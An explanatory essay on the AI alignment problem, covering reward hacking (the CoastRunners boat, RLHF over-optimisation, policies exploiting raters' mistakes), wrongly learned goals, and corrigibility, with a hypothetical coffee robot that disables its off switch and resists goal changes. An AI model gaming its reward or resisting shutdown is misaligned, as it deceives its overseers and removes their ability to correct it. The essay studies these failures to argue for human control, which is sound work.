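# The AI alignment problem in learning values from human feedback, and the case for keeping humans in the loop

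## What is the alignment problem, and why learn values from people?

The alignment problem is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what the people it serves intend. It arises because engineers write an objective, a rule that scores behaviour, instead of specifying the behaviour they want line by line. A learning algorithm then adjusts the system until the score is high, without protecting anything the objective leaves out.

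The objective of a board game is easy to write down because the rules define winning. But nobody can write a complete objective for most of what people want from an assistant or a self-driving car. In value learning, a system infers what people want from their choices, ratings or behaviour, so engineers need not state it in advance. The system therefore relies on human judgement. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find that judgement at every stage of alignment training, from choosing the data to supervising the system in use. They think researchers have studied it far too little.

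### From Wiener to Russell

The classic statement of the problem is in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). The mathematician Norbert Wiener noted that checkers programs could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and asked what would happen when people gave such machines larger jobs. The owner of a factory programmed to maximize bottle output may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learns warfare from a war game with badly chosen rules for victory may win on points at the cost of national survival. He argued that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, because it acts too fast and irrevocably, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

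Wiener's warning has two conditions, that the purpose is wrong and that nobody can step in before the damage is done. Later quotations often drop the part about speed, and so leave out the second condition.

Both conditions also appear in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. He observes that AI took its idea of intelligence from philosophy and economics, which define it as choosing the actions most likely to achieve one's own goals. He calls the approach built on this idea the standard model, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that the mistake was to apply a definition meant for humans, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives, to machines, which ought to pursue ours. In a passage of the book quoted by AI and Faith,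 he allows that the standard model works if the objective is complete and correct, or if people can easily reset the machine. He expects neither to hold as AI grows more powerful. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell argues that a highly competent machine and people who specify their preferences imperfectly are enough to cause the problem, even if the machine is neither malicious nor conscious. His remedy, a machine that is uncertain about its objective and therefore defers to people, is part of the case for human control.

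### A boat that never finished

In 2016 the AI company OpenAI trained a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that improves by trial and error on a numerical reward, to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most human players understand the goal as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

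Let U be what the designer wants, here a fast finish, and let R be the proxy, a measurable stand-in for U, here the score. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. The designer wants the policy with the highest expected U, but training looks for the one with the highest expected R, because R is what a computer can calculate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines the difference U − R as the proxy gap. A gap can be harmless. If R were always U plus ten, for example, the best policy would stay the same. The gap can do harm when R ranks two outcomes in the opposite order from U, because training can then move from the better outcome to the worse one and count this as an improvement.

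DeepMind (2020) traces the boat's behaviour to a shaping reward, a bonus for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn. The boat earned bonuses from the targets in the lagoon on every lap. Such bonuses can change the best policy unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that each bonus equals the progress made between two positions, so a loop back to the start earns nothing in total.

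This general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The score was probably a decent measure of how well humans raced, since people trying to win hit targets on their way round. Training broke that link by searching through behaviour that no racer had any reason to try. The same survey describes a similar pattern in today's large models. At first, outputs with a high R tend to be good. Stronger optimisation then produces kinds of output that the evaluator's training data hardly covered, and their scores depend on superficial features.

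A hypothetical delivery robot provides a numerical example of the rise and fall. It has ten units of effort to divide between speed and care, and U = √speed + √care. The designer can measure only speed, so R = speed.

| Speed (R) | Care | U |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Training on R raises U at first. Past the midpoint, R keeps rising but U falls, and the robot with the highest possible R has a lower U than the one the designer started with.

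Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Suppose people care about L attributes of the world, all of which draw on limited resources, and the proxy counts only J of them, where J < L. If optimisation settles anywhere, every uncounted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Under the theorem's conditions, for any given level of U, optimisation ends below that level if those lowest values are low enough.

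This is also why a longer list of rules does not solve the problem. OpenAI could have penalized the boat for driving backwards, hitting a target twice and catching fire. Each rule makes the score account for one more attribute, but optimizing the score can still sacrifice whatever it leaves out. To know the list was complete, a designer would have to foresee every way of scoring well.

It is less clear how much pessimism this justifies. Two reward functions are unhackable if no change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) proves that, over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, two functions that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. A constant reward is useless as a goal. Over a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs do exist. *Fragility of Value under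 Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any misspecification, however small, leaves room for a catastrophic proxy. But the proof constructs a rather unnatural function, and the paper expects the most natural proxies to be well aligned if they are held to a strict enough condition.

The strength of the optimisation matters too. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about U. But under a mild condition, for any amount of information, there is some proxy with which a suitably constrained agent improves on the present state of affairs. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on how the distribution of the proxy's errors affects selection. Harder selection keeps helping when extreme errors are rarer than extreme true successes,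 but as extreme errors become relatively more common, it first stops helping and then does harm. These results support the claim that strongly optimising R can lower U, but not the claim that every proxy leads to catastrophe. Theorems about which proxies could exist are also of little use for judging the ones engineers choose.

People can recognise a failure that nobody foresaw, which a list of rules cannot do. Anyone who watches the boat for ten seconds knows that something is wrong. The remedies OpenAI suggested at the time included demonstrations, because nearly every human would head for the finish, and human evaluation of the agent's runs. Even a very small amount of evaluation might have prevented the circling. The best-known method of learning from human judgement today is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system to score well with a model of those judgements.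 These methods still rely on a proxy. R is now a rater's approval, or a prediction of it, and Goodhart's law applies to approval as well.

### A wrong goal, or a wrongly learned one

The boat agent did what its training rewarded, so the fault lay in the reward. A system can also go wrong when the reward is right, if training leaves it with a different goal that happened to earn the same reward.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) named the two problems in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the training objective and what the programmers intend. Inner alignment means closing the gap between the training objective and the objective the trained system pursues. The paper reserves "inner alignment" for a "mesa-optimiser", a learned system that internally searches through options and ranks them by an objective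 of its own. It described the conditions that produce a mesa-optimiser as very poorly understood in 2019. Many later writers apply the term "inner alignment" more loosely, to any system that learns a different goal from the one its designers trained it on.

Their toy example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Rewarding the agent for reaching something red would have given the same result in every training maze, so we can't tell from a perfect training record which rule it has learned. In new mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the door, or it may navigate just as skilfully to a red object. The original reward no longer helps at that point, because the agent's actions depend only on what it has learned.

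Human feedback addresses outer alignment directly, by replacing a guessed formula with judgements of actual behaviour. It addresses inner alignment only in part. In the red-door mazes, even a careful rater will give full marks both to an agent that seeks doors and to one that seeks red things. Her ratings can separate the two only if the training includes a maze in which they behave differently. Somebody has to think of including that maze, just as the author of a list of rules has to think of the cases it should cover.

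### Aligned to what?

So far U has stood for "what the designer wants", which can mean several things. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and found values, goals and preferences used interchangeably as the target. The philosopher Iason Gabriel had already distinguished six possible targets in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020).

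They differ even on ordinary requests. For example, a man who gambles heavily might type "find me the fastest loan you can" and offer as security the flat he owns with his sister.

| Target | What the system does | On the loan request |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What he literally tells it | Picks the lender that pays out soonest, at a ruinous rate |
| Expressed intentions | What he means | Looks for quick money on terms he can bear |
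| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour suggests he prefers | Offers a larger credit line, since he usually borrows to bet |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if rational and well informed | Finds a small, cheap loan: knowing the odds, he would still bet, only less |
| Interests | What is objectively best for him | Finds no loan and directs him to debt advice |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as he or his society defines this | Refuses to touch the flat without his sister's consent |

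Gabriel objects to every one of them. A system may follow instructions too literally, as when King Midas was granted his wish that everything he touched turn to gold. It may need a working model of language and culture to follow intentions, and people sometimes intend harm. Revealed preferences have a technical weakness as well as moral ones, because many different reward functions fit any observed behaviour. They also provide little information about rare situations such as emergencies, and people may have learned to want less because they have had little. Even preferences based on full information may include a considered wish to hurt oneself or others. Interests leave open how to weigh one person's good against another's, since theft, for example, may well be in the thief's interest. Aligning a system with values requires deciding whose values count and who gets to choose.

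The usual short definition of alignment, doing what people intend, matches the second row. Training data tend to be closer to the third, since clicks and choices are what companies can collect. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough. Gabriel favours principles that combine several of the targets, and he thinks the hard part is finding a fair way for people who disagree to choose them. Learning from data doesn't remove that problem, because somebody still has to decide whose behaviour the system learns from, and a record of how people behave can't settle how they ought to.

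### Three places for a person in the loop

A human in the loop is a person whose judgement a system needs in order to learn, act or continue. These are different roles, and people who recommend "keeping humans in the loop" do not always say which they mean.

A rater provides the training signal by comparing or scoring outputs. Her judgements shape the policy, but nobody consults her when the system later acts. When an overseer must approve actions, the system drafts a payment or a command, and nothing happens until he agrees. An overseer with the power to correct or stop the system lets it run and steps in when something looks wrong, by changing its course, sending it back for retraining or switching it off. In the boat example, the rater would have marked down recordings of the circling, the approver would have refused the turn into the lagoon, and the overseer who could stop the system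 would have ended the run when the fire started.

Each job guards against something different. Ratings can repair a wrong R, but they cover only behaviour that turns up in training. Approval can catch a single bad act whatever its cause, including a wrongly learned goal, provided that the overseer can tell that the act is bad and has time to look. With the power to stop, nobody has to judge each step, but somebody has to notice the problem in time. This power also depends on deference, the system's readiness to let a person decide, correct it or switch it off. Evidence about one job therefore does not apply to the others. Raters may greatly improve a chatbot whose errors an overseer would still miss, and a working off switch does not prove that anybody will know when to press it. Wiener compared this last problem to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient with sound muscles cannot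 stand up because he gets no signal of where his limbs are.

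## How does an AI system learn values from human feedback?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the best behaviour under a given reward, while the inverse version assumes that the observed behaviour is already the best and searches for a reward that would make it so. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) solved this problem for Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. They described all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and derived three algorithms for extracting a reward from behaviour.

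Many different rewards usually fit the same behaviour. Suppose a woman cycles to work every day. She may enjoy the exercise, want to save the fare or hate crowded trains, and each of these goals would make cycling her best choice. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because then no choice is better than any other. IISc's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, presents a secondary objective as the usual solution. For example, the algorithm might pick the fitting reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This yields a single answer, but the extra criterion comes from the engineer, not the cyclist.

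### Why comparisons took over

Learning from demonstrations also requires somebody who can do the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to teach behaviour that people can recognise but not perform, such as the movements of a robot with many joints and a body unlike ours. A person could reward the robot by hand as it practises, but such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. The researchers therefore trained a reward model, a second network that predicts human judgements and turns them into a score, so that people had to give feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment.

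The raters watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. They could also call a tie or decline to compare. The researchers preferred comparisons to numerical scores because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. In the simulated robot tasks, reward models that predicted comparisons also worked much better than those that predicted scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In Atari video games, neither kind was consistently better.

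In the best-known result, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, and they had no obvious way to write a reward for a backflip by hand. On eight standard robot tasks, where a true reward existed but the agent never saw it, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on that reward. Atari games were harder. Even with 5,500 human comparisons, the agent could not get past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

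The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the team collected them all at the start of training, agents sometimes learned bizarre behaviour. In Pong, one agent avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same rally could go on indefinitely. The early clips showed only unskilled play, and the reward model had learned only part of the goal. Because nobody compared newer clips, the agent kept maximising that part.

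### InstructGPT

Five years later, OpenAI applied the same idea to a general-purpose language model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) retrained GPT-3 to follow instructions and called the resulting models InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of web pages, which is a different objective, and making a model bigger does not change its objective. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

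The gap was wider when the models were the same size, with raters choosing the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only information from the input, InstructGPT models made things up in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. InstructGPT did not improve significantly on GPT-3 in two standard tests of social bias.

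The main judges came from the same team of about 40 contractors that had supplied the training data, so InstructGPT might have learned their particular tastes. But a separate group of raters who had supplied none of the data preferred it at about the same rate. This is decent evidence that the training generalised beyond the original team, but not that the model had learned human values at large. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned GPT-3 to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers.

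### RLHF step by step

RLHF for a language model usually begins with imitation. Raters write good answers to a set of prompts, about 13,000 for InstructGPT, and the model trains to reproduce them. The trained model is the starting policy, written π_ref, which assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt.

The developers then sample several answers to each prompt from this policy, and raters compare them. To save time, OpenAI asked its raters to rank four to nine answers at once. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

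Next comes the reward model, which gives an answer y the score r(y). A formula called the Bradley-Terry model links scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If responses A and B have equal scores, there is a 50 percent chance that a rater prefers A, and that chance rises towards 100 percent as A's score increases relative to B's. Chess ratings work the same way, using the difference between two players' ratings to predict who wins. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices in the data as probable as possible.

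The formula uses only the differences between scores. Scores of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as scores of −5 and −6, so a comparison of two answers shows which is better but not whether either is good. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt also leaves the best policy unchanged. The lack of a fixed zero point therefore doesn't harm this kind of training, but it would matter to anyone using the score to judge whether an answer is good enough to use.

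In the last step the policy π answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average of r(y) − β · KL(π, π_ref).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy π has moved from the reference policy π_ref. It is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers the new policy gives, and it is zero if the policy has not changed. The weight β sets how heavily training penalises this divergence, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

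Developers need the penalty because the reward model was trained only on answers like those of the starting policy, so its scores for very different answers are unreliable. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports, citing earlier experiments, that without the penalty language models often learn to produce nonsense that scores well.

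### What becomes of a 75 percent preference

The best policy under this objective has an exact form. The probability of each answer is proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and raters prefer A 75 percent of the time. The odds are three to one, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of ln 3, about 1.10. Training then multiplies the model's starting odds of answering A rather than B by 3^(1/β).

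| β | Odds multiplied by | A's share if it starts at 50% | A's share if it starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 81 | 98.8% | 90% |

The policy matches the raters' split only if it starts out giving the answers equal probability and β = 1. With a smaller β, training exaggerates the raters' preference, and an answer they chose a quarter of the time can almost disappear.

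If B scores 0 and A scores 1.10, with an even start and β = 0.5, the penalised objective is highest when the policy picks A 90 percent of the time, for a net of 0.80. Picking A 75 percent of the time gives a reward of 0.82 and a penalty of 0.07, for a net of 0.76. Always picking A raises the reward to 1.10 but also raises the penalty to 0.35, for a net of 0.75.

Whether sharpening is desirable depends on the question. If 75 percent of raters prefer the correct answer to a sum, nobody wants the system to give the wrong one a quarter of the time. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that is 90 percent sure the answer is yes, which should say "probably" every time instead of "yes" nine times and "no" once. But some preferences are about the whole range of outputs, such as the balance of men and women in a set of stories, and losing variety is then a failure. A 75 percent preference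 produces the same reward gap whether the other 25 percent of choices were mistakes or considered judgements.

### The same objective without a reward model

Reinforcement learning on a language model is costly and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip it, which they called direct preference optimisation (DPO). They started from the formula for the best policy and solved it for the reward:

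r(y) = β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt.

The shared term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, because only the difference between two scores counts. What remains predicts the raters' choices directly from the policy's own probabilities:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β · ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β · ln(π(B)/π_ref(B))).

Developers can therefore adjust the policy until this formula fits the recorded comparisons. If people again prefer A 75 percent of the time, A and B start out equally likely, and β = 0.5, the formula gives 0.75 only when the policy makes A nine times as likely as B, which again gives A a 90 percent probability. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with larger changes for pairs that the current policy ranks in the wrong order.

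In tests with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as standard RLHF at controlling the sentiment of a text, summarising and single-turn dialogue. DPO is simpler, but it still uses a proxy, because the policy also acts as the reward model and learns from a limited set of comparisons. The proxy can therefore be over-optimised, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that this happens under both DPO and RLHF.

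### Too much of a good score

Over-optimisation is a case of Goodhart's law in which, past some point, answers get worse as the reward model's predicted score rises. Measuring it with human raters would require an enormous number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a large "gold" reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

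They did this partly by reinforcement learning and partly by best-of-n sampling, in which the system writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under best-of-n follows

gold score = d · (a − b·d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. It peaks at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted a run with n up to 60,000.

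Well-behaved random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall, because the true score would then keep rising, only more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Length is the standard example. If longer answers are better throughout the data, the reward model learns that longer is better, and the policy then writes answers so long that this stops being true. Gao and colleagues had seen policies produce very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. Evaluators now commonly control for length when they compare models, according to the review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes more generally that reward learning often picks up things that correlate with human feedback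 instead of its causes.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. Somewhat surprisingly, a larger policy did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, although the experiment covered only two sizes. The KL penalty kept the policy from drifting as far from its starting point, much as ending the training early would have done, but it did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

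Fresh feedback should help more, because new comparisons cover the answers the policy has recently begun to give. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers split the same amount of optimisation into k rounds and retrain the reward model before each, the gain grows with log k. Going from one round to two would then add as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes later experiments by Wolf and colleagues that fit this pattern, in which repeated retraining slowed over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

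### What newer work adds

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much the amount of data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the limit on KL divergence. The achievable improvement over the starting policy then grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

How much a policy learns from human feedback is limited by the amount of data or by how far the policy moves during training, whichever is smaller. The policy risks over-optimisation if it moves further than the data can support, and it wastes data if it hardly moves.

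The reasoning treats training as a search for the best of many possible answers, whose qualities are independent draws from a bell curve. Comparisons therefore give no information about answers they do not include, so the system can do no better than find the best answer the raters saw. The best of ten draws lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and under these assumptions no better method of fitting the reward can change this.

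To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained much smaller reward models on these labels and used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. The formula fitted the results well, even when added noise reversed about a third of the labels. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40 percent.

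The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is strong, but the evidence for the exact formula is weaker. For the smallest reward model, a curve in plain log M fitted almost as well as the formula without noise and slightly better with noise. The experiments also reselected or reweighted answers from one fixed model instead of training a new policy. As in Gao and colleagues' study, the judge was a machine, so the curves in both studies leave out a further gap between what raters choose and what they, or anyone else, actually want.

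Other recent work tries to improve the reward model itself. One approach trains several reward models and treats disagreement among them as a warning that the policy is producing answers unlike those in their training data. This should catch errors that differ between models, but it will miss errors they all share, such as overrating long answers. Another approach uses generative reward models, which write out a verdict and the reasons for it instead of returning only a number. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) follows earlier evaluations in distinguishing a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons from the quality of the policy it trains. The two can differ because training pushes the policy towards answers that the fixed set may not contain.

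### Where the process can fail

Over-optimisation is one of many problems with RLHF. Casper and colleagues sorted the known problems by the stage at which they arise. They classed 13 as tractable, meaning that better methods could reasonably address them within RLHF, and 10 as fundamental, meaning that overcoming them would take a method that is no longer RLHF.

| Stage | Fundamental problems | Some tractable problems |
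|---|---|---|
| Feedback | People judge difficult tasks badly; answers can mislead them; good data cost more; richer forms of feedback take more effort | Careless mistakes; unrepresentative, biased or malicious raters |
| Reward model | A reward function is a poor fit for one person's values; a single one cannot represent a diverse society; correct labels can still yield a wrong reward model; optimising an imperfect proxy leads to reward hacking | Testing a reward model is difficult and expensive |
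| Policy | Correct rewards in training can still lead to bad behaviour in use; optimal agents tend to seek power | Loss of variety; weakness against hostile prompts; biases from the original training text |

Their example shows how much a comparison leaves out. Raters always see that option A is worth 1. Option B is worth 10, but they notice this only 40 percent of the time and otherwise rate it 0. In a direct comparison, A wins 60 percent of the time, although B's average rating is four times as high. RLHF would then make matters worse. If the model initially chooses A and B equally often and β = 0.25, the best policy under RLHF chooses A about 84 percent of the time. Numerical scores would show how strongly people prefer B when they notice its value, but scores take more effort to give and vary more from rater to rater.

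Calling these problems "fundamental" is a judgement rather than a proven result, and Casper and colleagues call the boundary soft. They also think that better practice can ease many of the fundamental problems, even if it can't remove them. Some of the ten also arise outside RLHF. Any method that uses paid human judgements involves a trade-off between cost and quality, and in the red-door mazes the agent could learn the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. The entry on power needs more caution than the others because it draws on theory about optimal agents, and a language model is not an optimal agent when a penalty keeps it near its starting policy. The entries in the feedback row are the most serious for human control. If raters cannot recognise a good answer, a perfect reward model will predict their mistakes, and a perfect training algorithm will produce answers that exploit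 them.

### Where people come in now

In 2017, a person made every comparison used to train the backflip. As of 2026, developers get part of the training signal from other sources. A program can run a model's code against tests, or check the final answer to a mathematics problem against a key. Another language model can also make the comparisons, often following written instructions from people. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

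This moves human judgement to other parts of the process. People choose the tasks, write the tests and answer keys, and decide what the AI rater's instructions should say. They also still write demonstrations and compare answers, especially where no program can check the result, as with tact or the soundness of personal advice. Voudouris and colleagues also count the people who audit a model as a source of human judgement. They see the central challenge as amplifying human supervision so that it stays reliable as systems produce more behaviour than people can monitor and do work beyond unaided human expertise.

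Replacing human feedback with automatic signals has drawbacks that a count of human labels does not capture. A careless sentence in the instructions to an AI rater can affect every comparison it makes, while a careless human rater spoils only her own. Test suites are also proxies, since code can pass every test and still fail at the job. Automatic signals are cheaper and more consistent than human ratings, but their mistakes are consistent too, which means a policy can learn to exploit them.

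People therefore still have to check the result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that a high reward-model score is not enough, and that developers should also test the finished system against human judgements kept out of training, and with hostile prompts and safety tests. New raters can expose a model that has only learned the quirks of the old ones. But as Casper and colleagues point out, such a test measures human approval, which training also rewarded. An answer that fools people in general will therefore do well in both training and the test.

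## Why is keeping humans in the loop proposed as the remedy?

When ordinary software goes wrong, its developers can stop it, change it and restart it, so they can release it while it is still imperfect. Keeping humans in the loop is meant to preserve that option for AI. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) observed that people could correct the AI systems of the time this way, but a system as capable as a human might be able to interfere with the correction.

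The argument for human control has four steps:

1. People cannot write down in advance everything they want from a capable system.
2. Some of the resulting mistakes come to light only when the system is in use.
3. A system that is certain of a wrong goal has reason to resist correction, because correction would stop it from achieving that goal.
4. The system should therefore stay uncertain about what people want, keep learning from them and let them stop it.

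The boat that circled a lagoon instead of racing illustrates the first two steps. Soares and colleagues describe another case, in which researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One solution used the tracks of its circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers, which probably nobody would have thought to rule out beforehand.

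The third step does not assume an instinct for survival. Suppose a robot maximises its chance of fetching coffee, and expects to succeed 90 percent of the time if its off switch works and 99 percent if it disables the switch. Disabling the switch is then the better plan. The robot also has reason to resist having its goal changed to making tea, since it would then be less likely to fetch coffee. But this step applies only to systems that can plan around their own correction, which excludes the boat agent, since it had no way to touch its off switch.

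The fourth step is a proposal, and other responses are also consistent with the first three steps. Developers could instead keep systems too limited to interfere with correction, or not build capable systems at all.

### Reasons that do not depend on a faulty goal

Even if engineers could write down exactly what people want today, people's values would still change. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, points out that many people now reject views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech that were common a few decades ago. A system with a fixed goal would keep applying the old views. Facts also change. In one of his examples, an AI system helps a drug company optimise how a protein binds, which is harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar interaction. Somebody then has to be able to withdraw permission for the work.

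Another argument is about legitimacy. Even if a system allocated hospital beds exactly as patients would choose on reflection, patients could still object that nobody they can vote out or appeal to made the decision. Meeting this objection requires control by people with the right to decide. An engineer with an off switch would not be enough, because the engineer has no more democratic authority than the system does. Gabriel has a similar aim in proposing a fair process for choosing principles when people disagree about values. Großmann finds this more plausible than searching for the one correct set of values, but notes that people must then agree on what makes a process fair.

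Accountability is another reason to keep humans in the loop. If a bank's system wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant can question the employee who approved the refusal, and the bank can discipline that employee. Holding the employee responsible makes sense only if they had the time, information and authority to decide otherwise, because without these they would be blamed for a decision they did not control.

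### A game in which only the human knows the goal

Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley expressed the fourth step mathematically. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes value learning as a game, called CIRL, between a human and a robot. The game starts with a randomly chosen goal, θ. Only the human sees it, but both players know how likely each possible goal was. On every turn, both observe the situation, choose an action and see what the other did. They then receive the same reward, which depends on θ.

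In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the robot's reward is the human's reward, so the robot benefits from learning the goal and the human benefits from teaching it. CIRL differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in two ways. First, a robot that simply adopted the reward it inferred from a sleepy person's behaviour would try to get coffee for itself, whereas a CIRL robot tries to get coffee for her. Second, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. Watching her make coffee in the most efficient way is a poor lesson, because it does not show where the spare supplies are or what to do if somebody leaves the pot on the hot plate.

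In one of the paper's examples, a woman makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48, and the robot starts with every division of value between the two equally likely. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot learns only that she values paperclips more, so its average estimate of their value is 0.75, and it makes 90 of them, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1.00, which is 0.04 less, but the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 3.2 more.

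Teaching matters because several goals can fit the same behaviour, as with the woman who cycles to work. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a robot watching such a choice stays unsure of the goal even if the person is perfectly rational.

Working out the best strategies for both players is also computationally demanding. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the complexity by an exponential factor and drops the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. But the original model has only one human, who knows their own goal and whose goal never changes, so it leaves out disagreement between people and the argument from changing values.

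### The off-switch game

The best-known result about deference comes from a smaller game, which several of the same researchers presented in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot is considering an action. Let U be the action's value to the human compared with doing nothing. She knows U, but the robot has only probabilities. It has three options:

- It can act without asking, which is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's probabilities.
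- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. A rational human allows it if U is positive and otherwise switches the robot off, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. The average payoff from deferring is therefore never lower than that from acting or switching off, and it is strictly higher whenever the robot thinks the action might be good but might also be bad.

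Suppose a gardening robot is considering whether to cut down an old tree. There is a 70 percent chance that the owner would be glad of the light, which makes U = +10, and a 30 percent chance that she loves the tree, which makes U = −15. Then

acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5, and

deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The difference of 4.5 is the expected loss that her veto prevents.

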